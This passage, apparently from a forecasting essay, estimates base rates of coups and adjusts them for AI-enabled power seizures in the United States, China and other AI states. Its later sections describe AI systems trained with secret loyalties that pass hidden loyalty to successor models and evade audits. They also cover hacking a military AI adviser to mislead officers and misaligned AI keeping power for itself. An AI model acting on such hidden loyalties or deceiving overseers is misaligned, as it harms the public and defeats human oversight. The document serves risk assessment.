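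Limiting the class to long-standing democracies leaves fewer country-years. Twenty-one countries were democracies by about 1950 and rich by the 1970s: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Israel and fifteen in western Europe. From 1970 to 2025 they had 21 × 56 = 1,176 country-years and no successful coups. The next table applies the rules to both classes and to Przeworski and Limongi's original data. It also shows the results if a single event turns out to belong in the class, which raises the upper bound to about 4.7 / n.

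| Class | Successes | Country-years | Upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rich democracies | 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| All rich democracies | 1 | 2,000 | 0.24% | 0.10% | 0.075% |
| 21 old, rich democracies | 0 | 1,176 | 0.26% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| 21 old, rich democracies | 1 | 1,176 | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Przeworski and Limongi, to 1990 | 0 | 619 | 0.48% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

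Counting one successful coup instead of none doubles Laplace's estimate and triples the Jeffreys estimate. This could easily happen, because Thailand's income per person in 2014 was almost exactly $7,000 in 1985 dollars, after a rough conversion for inflation. Whether the class of all rich democracies contains a successful coup may therefore depend on the source of the income data.

Counting attempts as well as successes provides a check that does not rely on a count of zero. Only the attempts in Spain in 1981 and Turkey in 2016 meet Powell and Thyne's definition and occurred in countries clearly above $7,000. Two attempts in 2,000 country-years is a rate of 0.1 percent. If half of such attempts succeed, the rate of successful coups is about 0.05 percent, the same as Laplace's estimate. If a third succeed, as in Europe, it is about 0.03 percent. Przeworski and Limongi's model predicts a similar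 rate, 0.06 percent, though it also includes self-coups and uses data from some of the same years.

These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because the rules treat each country-year as a separate trial. The 1,176 country-years come from only 21 countries, most of them allies that shared decades of peace and growth. A long depression could raise the risk in all of them at once, and the record contains no example of how they would respond.

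### China and other one-party states

Few of these figures apply to China. Przeworski and Limongi's table covers the fall of democracies, and they counted a dictatorship as continuing when one dictator replaced another, so a coup inside the Chinese Communist Party would not appear in their data. Their data also include only 30 country-years of dictatorship above $7,000, which is roughly where China's income is now.

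China has had no successful coup since 1950. With only 76 country-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.9 percent, which is higher than the rate for the average country. A better reference class is states where a communist party controls the army through its own officials. Fifteen countries fit this description for all or much of the period since 1950: China, the Soviet Union and its six European allies, Albania, Yugoslavia, Mongolia, North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba. Together they had about 740 country-years up to 2025.

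The 740 country-years include only one attempt that clearly meets Powell and Thyne's definition, the failed one against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, after the Soviet party had given up its legal monopoly on power. With no successes, the upper bound on the annual chance of a successful coup is 0.41 percent, Laplace's estimate is 0.13 percent and the Jeffreys estimate is 0.07 percent.

Several events are hard to classify, however. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him with the help of the KGB, but they did it through a vote of the party's Central Committee. In October 1976, four weeks after Mao Zedong's death, his successor Hua Guofeng ordered the arrest of the Gang of Four, a group of powerful radicals that included Mao's widow. Some historians call this a coup, but Hua was already the head of government. Chinese authorities accused Marshal Lin Biao of plotting to kill Mao in 1971,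 and outsiders still cannot establish how far the plot went. If Khrushchev's removal counts as a successful coup, Laplace's estimate doubles to 0.27 percent.

The estimate depends even more on which countries the class includes. In Afghanistan in 1979 and Grenada in 1983, rival communists overthrew the leader by force. Including both countries adds two successful coups but fewer than 20 country-years, which raises Laplace's estimate to about 0.4 percent. A class of all one-party states would have a still higher rate, since soldiers overthrew single-party governments in Ghana in 1966, Mali in 1968 and Niger in 1974. There is good reason to leave those three out, because their ruling parties had much weaker control over their armies than China's has. The case for excluding Afghanistan and Grenada is weaker, because the main difference is that their regimes were new.

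A reasonable estimate of the chance of a successful coup against China's leader is therefore 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year. Coup data are much less useful for the ruler scenario there. In 2018, China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by following the constitution's amendment procedure. A leader who can change the law so easily has little need to seize power illegally, so a low count of self-coups would not show that power is shared.

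### How narrow a class should be

A forecaster can always reduce the number of coups in a reference class to zero by adding conditions. Suppose someone starts with rich democracies, notices Thailand, and adds a requirement of twenty years of democracy. Venezuela still qualifies, because it had been democratic since 1958 and was about as rich as parts of western Europe in the 1970s. Yet it had two coup attempts in 1992, and plotters removed President Hugo Chávez for two days in 2002. The forecaster can exclude Venezuela too, by requiring that the country not depend on oil. Each condition sounds sensible, but if the forecaster adds it to remove an awkward case, the final count of zero is partly a result of that choice.

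The list of 21 countries has a version of this problem. People recognise those countries as stable democracies partly because they have stayed democratic. A forecaster making such a list in 1975 might well have included Venezuela.

Narrowing the set of countries also gives misleading results under the rules for zero events. Laplace's rule gives 0.08 percent for the 21 democracies, but 1 / 78, or 1.3 percent, for the United States alone, which has 76 country-years since 1950. Nothing about the United States suggests that a coup is more likely there than in the other 20. The estimate is about fifteen times higher only because there are fewer country-years of data to outweigh the rule's starting assumption.

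To limit these problems, a forecaster should choose the conditions before looking at the cases and have a reason for each one that does not depend on the result. The age of a democracy qualifies because Baker and colleagues found fewer coup events in older regimes across their whole sample, even after accounting for income.

It also helps to combine the narrow class with a broader one, by counting the broad rate as a small amount of extra data. The rate for an average country since 1992 is 0.9 percent a year under Powell and Thyne's definition. If a forecaster treats this as worth 100 country-years of evidence about old, rich democracies, it contributes 0.9 of a coup. Adding the actual record of no coups in 1,176 country-years gives 0.9 / (100 + 1,176), or 0.07 percent a year. With a weight of 30 country-years the rate is 0.02 percent, and with 300 it is 0.18 percent.

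The weight is a judgement, but it makes the starting assumption visible, which Laplace's rule does not. The weight should be fairly low here because coup rates differ so much between kinds of country that the average is a poor guide to any one kind. A reasonable central estimate for the chance of a successful coup against the leader of an old, rich democracy is 0.05 percent a year, with a range from 0.02 to 0.3 percent. The central estimate gives a chance of about 0.5 percent over ten years, or 1 in 200.

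## What the rates yield for an AI-assisted coup

The 1 in 200 chance over ten years applies to an old, rich democracy where nobody has AI that could help with a coup. To adjust it for an AI-assisted coup in the United States, a forecaster has to judge how many more people would attempt one and how much more often they would succeed. The estimates below are the chances that someone illegally seizes control of the federal government and keeps it for at least seven days, within ten years and within thirty years of the end of 2026.

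### The prior before AI

| Reference class | Yearly rate | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries since 1950 | 2.0% | 18% | 45% |
| All countries since 1992 | 0.9% | 9% | 24% |
| All countries, last ten years | 0.7% | 7% | 19% |
| Old, rich democracies | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The yearly rate in the top row is forty times the rate in the bottom row. The United States belongs in the bottom row, since it is richer than almost every country that has had a coup and its constitution is older than nearly all of their governments. The yearly rate for such countries, 0.02 to 0.3 percent, gives a chance of 0.2 to 3 percent over ten years and 0.6 to 9 percent over thirty.

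These rates cover only coups against a sitting leader, so they leave out the scenario in which the ruler stages the coup. Rich democracies have had two failed self-coup attempts in about 2,000 country-years, in South Korea in 2024 and, by the Cline Center's labels, in the United States in 2021. They have had the same number of failed ordinary coup attempts, so 0.05 percent a year is a reasonable prior for self-coups too.

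The Laplace estimate of 0.05 percent for rich democracies may be somewhat low. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have recently looked much less robust against executive coups than against military ones, and he gave Hungary as an example. Counting Hungary as a successful self-coup would raise the estimate to 0.10 percent. Whether it should count is doubtful, because its government weakened the checks on its power gradually and mostly by passing laws.

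The calculations below use 0.05 percent unless otherwise noted. Including both kinds of coup roughly doubles the results, because when probabilities are small, the chance of either event is close to their sum.

### Two multipliers and a ceiling

The rate of successful coups is the attempt rate (A) times the success share (S). AI could change either one, so the estimate needs a multiplier for each:

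new rate = (a × A) × (s × S)

In rich democracies, the rate of coup attempts (A) is about 0.1 percent a year, based on the attempts in Spain in 1981 and Turkey in 2016. If half of attempts succeed (S = 0.5), the rate of successful coups without AI is 0.05 percent a year. If AI tripled the number of attempts (a = 3) and raised the share that succeed from 50 to 75 percent (s = 1.5), the rate of successful coups would be 0.3 percent × 75 percent = 0.225 percent a year, or 4.5 times the rate without AI.

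The success share cannot exceed 100 percent, so s cannot exceed 1 / S. Where half of attempts already succeed, s can be at most 2. An AI system that made every attempt succeed would therefore only double the yearly rate of successful coups, and the ten-year chance in a rich democracy would rise from 0.5 to 1 percent. Any larger increase has to come from more attempts.

The ceiling on how much AI could raise the success rate is higher where fewer attempts succeed. In Europe 4 of 12 attempts succeeded, so the rate could at most triple. Only 16 percent of the dissident coups in the Cline Center's data succeeded, so the ceiling for the company scenario might be about a sixfold increase. Auto-coups already succeed 75 percent of the time, so their success rate could rise by at most a third.

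The share of coup attempts that succeed in old, rich democracies is almost unknown. The attempts in Spain and Turkey both failed, but two attempts that each had a 50 percent chance of success would both fail a quarter of the time. A true share of 10 percent would also fit these failures, and it could rise as much as tenfold.

However, a higher ceiling on the multiplier does not mean a higher final probability, because with perfect success the rate of successful coups equals the attempt rate, whatever the success share was before. If only 10 percent of attempts succeed without AI, the rate of successful coups is 0.01 percent, and ten times that is 0.1 percent. If half succeed, the rate is 0.05 percent, and twice that is also 0.1 percent.

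The rate of attempts sets an upper limit on the chance of a successful coup, whatever share of attempts succeed. Rich democracies had five attempts of any kind in 2,000 country-years, including the two self-coups and the 1990 attack in Trinidad and Tobago, or 0.25 percent per country per year. If all such attempts succeeded, the chance of a coup in a given country would be about 2.5 percent over ten years and 7 percent over thirty. Five events is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95 percent range for that count (about 12 events) gives less than 6 percent over ten years. Anyone who estimates 10 percent for the next decade therefore has to assume that attempts will become more common.

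Coup attempts would probably become more common if success became more likely, since people who expect to fail mostly don't try. Forethought makes the same point about prevention, arguing that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. So it is inconsistent to assume that AI makes coups nearly certain to succeed but leaves the number of attempts unchanged.

### A worked estimate for the United States

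Nobody has measured either multiplier, so a forecaster can at best compare possible values with past changes. The multipliers in the example above are only illustrations. Tripling the attempt rate would be about as large a change as the one between the Cold War and the decades after it, when the worldwide rate in the Cline data fell from 10.0 to 3.1 percent. A success share of 75 percent would match the share for auto-coups.

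AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials does not yet exist, so the multipliers should not apply from the first day. Suppose it arrives after five years.

- Yearly rate for the first five years: 0.1% × 50% = 0.05%
- Yearly rate after that: 0.3% × 75% = 0.225%
- Chance in ten years: 1 − (0.9995⁵ × 0.99775⁵) = 1.4%
- Chance in thirty years: 1 − (0.9995⁵ × 0.99775²⁵) = 5.7%

Without AI, the chances would be 0.5 percent over ten years and 1.5 percent over thirty, so AI adds about 0.9 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively. The next table shows the results of changing each assumption while keeping the others fixed.

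| Assumption changed | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Prior of 0.02% a year | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Prior of 0.3% a year | 8.0% | 30% |
| AI does not affect attempts | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| AI raises attempts tenfold | 3.9% | 17% |
| Every attempt with AI succeeds | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| The AI is available from the start | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| The AI never arrives | 0.5% | 1.5% |
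| Self-coups added at the same rate | 2.7% | 11% |

The prior and the number of attempts affect the estimate most. Raising the share of attempts that succeed from 75 to 100 percent adds only 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year probability, so whether AI would guarantee a coup's success matters less than it may seem. The date when the AI arrives affects the ten-year estimate more than the thirty-year one.

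Anyone asking about the United States presumably wants to include a self-coup by the president, so the last row is the best central estimate. It implies a risk of 0.1 percent a year before such AI exists and 0.45 percent afterwards. The later figure ranges from 0.04 percent with the lowest prior and no effect from AI to 2.7 percent with the highest prior and the same multipliers as the central estimate.

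### What Davidson's 10 percent would require

Davidson's admittedly rough estimate of 10 percent for the United States works out to about 1.05 percent a year over ten years, or 21 times the prior of 0.05 percent. Over thirty years, it is 0.35 percent a year, or 7 times the prior. If the AI arrives only after five years, the multipliers must rise to 41 and 8 to reach the same 10 percent. Adding self-coups to the prior halves all four multipliers.

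A 10 percent chance within ten years works out to 1.05 percent a year, slightly above the rate for the average country since 1992. Someone who expects this has to believe that AI would make the United States about as prone to coups as an average country. A 10 percent chance within thirty years is much easier to accept, since it works out to 0.35 percent a year, which is only just outside the range for an old, rich democracy without AI.

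Davidson assigns about 40 percent to each of two steps, which correspond roughly to the chance that a company leader attempts something egregious and the share of such attempts that succeed. Historically, half of coup attempts have succeeded, so on his numbers the added danger comes entirely from more frequent attempts. A 40 percent chance of an attempt within ten years is equivalent to 5 percent a year, which is about fifty times the rate in rich democracies and above the worldwide average of 4.1 percent. If the 40 percent is spread over thirty years instead, the chance is 1.7 percent a year, or 17 times the rate in rich democracies.

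That comparison is loose because a chief executive who secretly trained an AI to be loyal to him and never used it would have taken Davidson's egregious step, but Powell and Thyne would not record a coup attempt.

An attempt rate of 1 percent a year may also be less extreme than the multiplier suggests. Suppose that twenty people, among them the president, the heads of a few AI companies and some senior officers, could attempt a coup without needing many others to agree. If every attempt succeeded, a 1.05 percent annual chance of a coup would require each of them to try with a probability of about 1 in 1,900 a year. The historical attempt rate, divided among the same twenty people, is 1 in 20,000 each. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that governments, companies and political factions will target the leading AI laboratories. If so, outsiders who want to capture a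 laboratory might also attempt a coup.

The multiplier could reach 21 only if the systems also arrived early in the decade, the government or the armed forces depended on them, they obeyed one person, and other people failed to notice or failed to act. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. That forecast requires only one such system, which would be far short of an automated army.

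Davidson sees large obstacles to a coup by a company. He told AXRP that a hidden loyalty could be discovered years later, if somebody invents a better test and runs it on an old model. He also doubts that a general-purpose model would directly control every drone and robot, so the plotters would have to extend their control to hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and security officers reviewed the designs. A president faces fewer technical obstacles because he can demand obedience openly and claim that the law allows it.

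A forecaster can also reach 10 percent without believing in a multiplier of 21. Suppose there is a 24 percent chance that AI raises the yearly risk to 5 percent, which is about 40 percent over ten years, and a 76 percent chance that it changes nothing, which leaves the ten-year risk at 0.5 percent. The overall ten-year chance is then 0.24 × 40 percent + 0.76 × 0.5 percent, or about 10 percent. Almost all of that estimate comes from the first case, in which the old rates no longer apply, even though the second case is more likely. Two people who agree about the coup data can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of twenty, if one gives the first case a 24 percent chance and the other gives it almost none.

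### Other published estimates

Few people have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup in a named country. Most available figures are for broader events, such as the end of democracy or extreme concentration of power.

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States, no time span | 10% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future, given aligned superintelligence this century | 23% |
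| Forecasting Research Institute | At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040, given rapid AI progress | 25% |
| MIT | Catastrophic harm from AI-driven power centralisation by 2030 | Over 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters. The eight democracies are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. "Rapid progress" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at roughly two, China and Russia, through 2040.

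If the eight countries had equal and independent risks, a 25 percent chance of at least two failures would imply a 12 percent chance for each, or 0.9 percent a year. The annual figure happens to equal the worldwide rate of successful coups since 1992, but it measures more than coups because a democracy can also become authoritarian through a series of lawful steps. The risks are also unlikely to be equal, and a high risk in one or two of the other countries would imply a lower one for the United States.

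The survey in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is harder to interpret. Its 272 experts gave power centralisation more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. But under the broad definition they used, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. They also gave all 24 risks in the survey, including fraud and discrimination, more than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe, so their estimate for power centralisation is weak evidence about coups in particular.

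Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described an America that still holds elections while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe. Such an outcome could count towards nonplus's 23 percent, but an estimate of the chance of a coup should leave it out.

Sceptics have mostly given reasons instead of numbers. 80,000 Hours considers the risk "high enough to be very concerning" but lists several ways power could stay distributed. AI may turn out less capable than expected, or improve too slowly for one developer to pull far ahead. Voters, journalists and officials would resist losing their power if they could see it happening. People who suspect that an AI has goals of its own may not trust it to carry out a coup for them. In a LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration*,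 a member of the research group EuroSafeAI gives no forecast and is open about being uncertain how large the problem is.

The closest thing to a sceptical forecast is about American democracy in general. Metaculus lists a forecast of the United States' score on the ten-point Democracy Index in 2040 alongside *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021). The estimate from 55 forecasters was 7.08, with a range of 6.26 to 7.68. The index classes a country as authoritarian at 4 or below, so these forecasters mostly expected a flawed democracy. Their range leaves out the extremes of the distribution, so it does not rule out a 10 percent chance of something much worse.

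### At least one of several AI states

Some readers will care more about the risk across all leading AI states than about the risk in the United States alone. If the countries' risks are independent, the chance of at least one AI-enabled coup is 1 minus the product of each country's chance of having none.

The risk estimate should vary by country. In a pilot index from *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, another LessWrong post, Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The group might consist of China and four old, rich democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. Under the assumptions of the worked estimate, each democracy has a 1.4 percent chance of a successful coup in ten years. China's prior for a coup against its leader is about 0.2 percent a year, and the same multipliers and arrival date raise its ten-year chance to 5.4 percent.

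The chance of at least one coup is then 1 − (0.986⁴ × 0.946), or about 10 percent. China accounts for half of that chance. The estimate excludes self-coups, and the multipliers for China are even more speculative than those for the United States.

Independence is a poor assumption because the same technology would raise the risk in every country at about the same time. For example, five imaginary countries could each have a 2 percent chance of a coup in ten years, with the risks either independent or shared. In the shared case, there is a 10 percent chance that dangerous AI becomes available everywhere, which gives every country a 20 percent risk, and a 90 percent chance that no country faces any risk. Each country's overall chance is still 2 percent.

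| Outcome in ten years | Independent risks | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one coup | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| Two or more coups | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Average number of coups | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If coups share a cause, the chance of at least one is lower than the independent calculation gives, but the chance of several is nearly seven times as high.

AI suppliers could create this kind of link directly. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. If several governments bought copies of the same model, one person who tampered with it could gain influence in all of them. Davidson proposes that a country use systems that two companies trained separately, since a hidden loyalty in one gives little reason to suspect the other. By the same logic, the risks to different governments would be closer to independent if they used different suppliers.

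A first coup could also change the risk elsewhere, by alarming other governments or by showing ambitious leaders that it can be done. This would affect the number of later coups but not the chance of at least one coup occurring at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show surprisingly little sign of a shared cause. If eight countries each had an independent 12 percent risk of becoming authoritarian, the chance of three or more doing so would be about 6 percent. The median expert gave 5 percent, and a strong common cause should have made that estimate higher. But each figure is a median across many people, so the two may not be consistent in the way one person's estimates would be.

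Davidson's estimate for AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, is also about 10 percent. The two risks are closely connected, so the estimates can't simply be added to get a 20 percent chance that a person or an AI seizes power. In an Alignment Forum discussion of Forethought's report, one participant argued that a person attempting an AI-enabled coup would have to trust the AI to seize power without much human supervision, which would give a misaligned system an easy opportunity to keep the power for itself. Some attempted coups could therefore end as AI takeovers.

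### Common errors

Confusing attempts with successes usually doubles the estimate. Treating the worldwide attempt rate of 4.1 percent as the rate of successful coups raises the chance over ten years from 18 percent to 34 percent. The mistake becomes obvious when the forecaster adds a multiplier for success, since doubling 4.1 percent gives 8.2 successful coups per 100 country-years from only 4.1 attempts. A multiplier above the ceiling also gives an impossible result, because tripling a success share of 50 percent gives 150 percent.

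Comparing a yearly figure with a cumulative one causes larger errors. Dividing Davidson's 10 percent by the yearly prior of 0.05 percent suggests that AI would have to multiply the risk by 200, but the correct multiplier is 21 if the 10 percent covers ten years and 7 if it covers thirty. This mistake may have occurred if a probability has no time span or exceeds 100 percent when multiplied by enough years.

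Worldwide figures are the easiest to misapply to one country. The 14 successful coups in the ten years to late November 2026 average 1.4 a year, so the chance of at least one somewhere in the world in a given year is about 75 percent. Even Syria and Thailand, with 8 successful coups each since 1950, have averaged only about 0.1 a year, or a yearly chance of about 10 percent. A higher yearly chance quoted for a stable democracy is almost certainly a figure for the world or a region.

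A yearly rate can also be checked against the historical record by multiplying it by the number of countries it is supposed to describe. A rate of 0.05 percent in 21 old, rich democracies implies one successful coup about every 95 years, which fits the record of none since 1970. The worldwide rate of 2.0 percent would imply one every two or three years in the same countries.

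## What AI scenarios contain that coup data leave out

The calculations so far treat an AI-enabled coup as an ordinary coup that happens or succeeds more often. It could also be a different kind of event, with features that the datasets exclude or that no past coup had. Some of these features make the base rate too low as an estimate for an AI-enabled coup, and others make it too high.

### Company leaders and rulers already in office

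Powell and Thyne exclude takeovers by company leaders, who are outside the state, and by rulers already in office. Their base rate would stay the same however often such takeovers happened, so it is too low for both scenarios.

For the ruler scenario, a forecaster can add back self-coups from other lists, at a rate of 0.25 to 0.7 successes per 100 country-years. The company scenario is harder to estimate. The closest category in the Cline data is the dissident coup, which made up nearly 30 percent of 975 events and succeeded 16 percent of the time. That is about 45 successes, or 0.4 per 100 country-years. Few of those plotters resembled the head of a large company, so this rate is a very loose guide.

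Companies have taken part in coups before. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson gave the example of the original "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country. Powell and Thyne's rules allow outside help as long as people inside the state carry out the coup, so their data may already include some coups that companies sponsored. Davidson had no example of an arms manufacturer using its own weapons to take power. He explained that soldiers with a strong commitment to the law have to operate the weapons, and that several suppliers would have to collude. Mercenary companies do have their own fighters, but Yevgeny Prigozhin turned back after his men marched towards Moscow in 2023.

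Arms manufacturers could serve as a reference class. Suppose that thirty large ones had each operated for 75 years without staging a coup. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the annual chance of a coup at 3 / 2,250, or 0.13 percent, per company and at 0.4 percent for three leading AI companies together. This is reassuring only if Davidson's two reasons continue to hold. They may not, because fully autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and a company that supplied all the military's AI would not need to collude with anyone.

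### Takeovers without an overt or illegal step

A coup attempt also has to be overt to enter the Powell–Thyne data. Forethought describes a takeover that would stay hidden until very late. A chief executive whose AI systems already do the company's research tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually the loyal systems design weapons for the army. Until the weapons are used against the government, Powell and Thyne would have nothing to record. The Cline Center could record a conspiracy, but only if somebody discovered it.

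The attempt rate therefore understates how many people are trying to take power. The successful-coup rate is less affected, since most seizures of power eventually become visible. Secrecy also weakens the evidence from recent years, because the absence of any AI-enabled coup so far doesn't show that nobody has started preparing one.

Some takeovers might involve no illegal step. Forethought mentions the possibility that a company could grow so much faster than the rest of the economy that it ends up owning most of a country's resources, without violence or lawbreaking. A president might not need to break the law at first either. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief, though he thinks this would defy the intention of the Constitution. The president could then ignore one limit on his power after another,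 and nobody could say on which day the coup happened. Coup lists don't contain such cases, so no adjustment of coup data can account for them. Data on how democracies decline would be a better starting point for forecasting them.

However, long preparation gives others more time to discover the plot. If auditors had a 20 percent chance of finding a secret loyalty each year, it would have only a 33 percent chance of going undetected for five years (0.8⁵). Officers who plan an ordinary coup usually have to keep their secret for much less time.

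### Why plotters need soldiers to expect success

An ordinary coup also depends on how soldiers react once it begins, which is the subject of Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh argues that officers mainly want to be on the winning side, because a wrong choice is dangerous and a divided army could start a civil war. Their choice therefore depends on what they expect other officers to do. Singh rejects two common views, that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and that it is like an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

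Singh analyses the problem with a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather agree than disagree. Suppose two commanders must each back the government or the coup. If they back different sides, their troops fight and both get 0. If both back the government, the commander who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both back the coup, these payoffs are reversed.

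Let q be the chance each commander gives to the other joining the coup. The commander who prefers the government expects a payoff of q × 1 from joining and (1 − q) × 2 from staying loyal, so he joins if q is above 2/3. The commander who prefers the coup joins if q is above 1/3. With these invented payoffs, news that raises q from 30 to 70 percent makes both join, even the one who prefers the government.

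Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a radio segment from after the failed 2016 Turkish coup, Singh explained that they seize a television or radio station and announce that they have already won. If commanders believe this, they go along with the coup and make it true. A broadcast works better than private messages because it creates common knowledge, meaning that each officer knows the others have heard the claim too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this idea to Michael Chwe's work on public rituals. A meeting can have the same effect. Davidson told AXRP that, in Singh's account, plotters often gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

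Singh's main statistical evidence is that coup attempts succeed more often when the plotters have higher rank. His data cover 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle, and captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers lead those from the bottom. Generals succeed more often than majors and colonels, even though commanders of fighting units should do especially well if force decided the outcome. Singh attributes the generals' advantage to their influence and their control over what other officers hear.

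Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) show a similar pattern with a newer dataset in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. They list 477 attempts by military officers from 1950 to 2017, of which 229 succeeded. They group plotters by closeness to political power instead of by rank. For example, they class Colonel Nasser's move against General Naguib in Egypt in 1954 as an elite coup because Nasser already belonged to the ruling junta. Political insiders led 191 attempts and other officers led 286. Albrecht and colleagues find that the insiders were much more likely to succeed. If insiders succeeded twice as often, their success rate would be about 69 percent and that of other officers about 34 percent. The overall rate of 48 percent would then be too low for insiders and too high for other officers.

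Singh also interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in coups or resisted them. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, and that they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed even though the top commanders supported it. Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were losing support. The plotters then doubted that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

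Some scholars dispute this reading of the evidence. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's *Seizing Power*, points out that high rank may help simply because generals control more force. Capozza's *When Coups Win* claims the opposite, that actors with the least firepower succeed most often. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that Singh's data begin only in 1950. In two earlier cases, ideology strongly influenced which side officers expected to win. During the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not abandon Hitler while he was alive. In Japan in 1936, a revolt collapsed after the emperor ordered his generals to put it down.

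Control of broadcasting does not guarantee success either. The Turkish plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, which Singh thinks lacked credibility, and they shut down CNN Türk only after President Erdoğan appeared on it. Soldiers in Benin announced their victory on television in 2025, but they failed too. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz discusses a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the message but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. The theory becomes hard to test if any failure can be blamed on a bad message.

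Even so, Singh's theory helps to explain how very small forces can win. Forethought cites coups by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Its third example is weaker. In Gabon in 1964 (Forethought misdates it to 1963), 150 soldiers deposed the president but held power for only about two days before French troops restored him, so the coup failed under the seven-day rule.

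An AI-enabled coup might therefore not require control of all the military's AI systems. Davidson thinks that secretly controlling 10 percent of them could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. AI could also change what human officers expect. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support. Past plotters could not send every commander a trusted private message at the same moment, so the historical success rate may underestimate the chance that a coup of this kind would succeed.

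### Replacing the people who might refuse

In every coup on record, the plotters needed help from people who could have refused. Forethought argues that advanced AI would remove this need by doing the work of soldiers, officials and other employees.

In some AI scenarios, the systems have singular loyalty, which means that they openly obey one leader or a small group. A head of state could insist that military robots follow his orders because he is the commander-in-chief. During a crisis, the army might deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the president, with no rule for which comes first. In other scenarios, the systems have secret loyalty, which means that they appear to serve an institution but work for somebody else.

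The third risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

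These factors can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose research systems openly obey him could order them to build secret loyalties into the systems the company sells. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army and whether those robots would take part in a coup.

Suppose a plot needs thirty people and each has a 95 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all thirty agree is 21 percent (0.95³⁰). If AI reduces the number to three, the chance rises to 86 percent. The base rate comes entirely from a time when plotters needed the larger group, so it is too low once they don't. Singh's theory might not apply then either, because a robot that always obeys its owner will do so regardless of what other robots do. A forecaster can account for the change only with multipliers like those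 in the estimate for the United States, and coup data do not show how large they should be.

People may well remain able to refuse for a long time. Forethought expects automation to be gradual, and expects the public and officials to press for military and government AI that follows the law. The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents in government is a sign that states may automate quickly, but clerical work is easier to automate than command of an army. As long as human soldiers hold most of the weapons, historical coup rates remain informative.

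### How long coup leaders stay in power

Powell and Thyne require only seven days in power for a coup to count as successful, and Albrecht and colleagues require ten. People who worry about AI-enabled coups usually fear rule that lasts for decades or never ends. The rate of successful coups is too high an estimate of that outcome, because many coup leaders soon lost power.

In a worldwide dataset of political leaders by Hein Goemans and his colleagues, 308 leaders came to power by irregular means, such as coups, between 1945 and 2015. Of these, 158 (51 percent) also lost power irregularly, compared with 14.5 percent of leaders who took office regularly. Zhu found that leaders who took power in coups had shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than leaders who extended their own rule through self-coups. The ruler scenario might therefore produce longer rule than a military coup even without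 AI.

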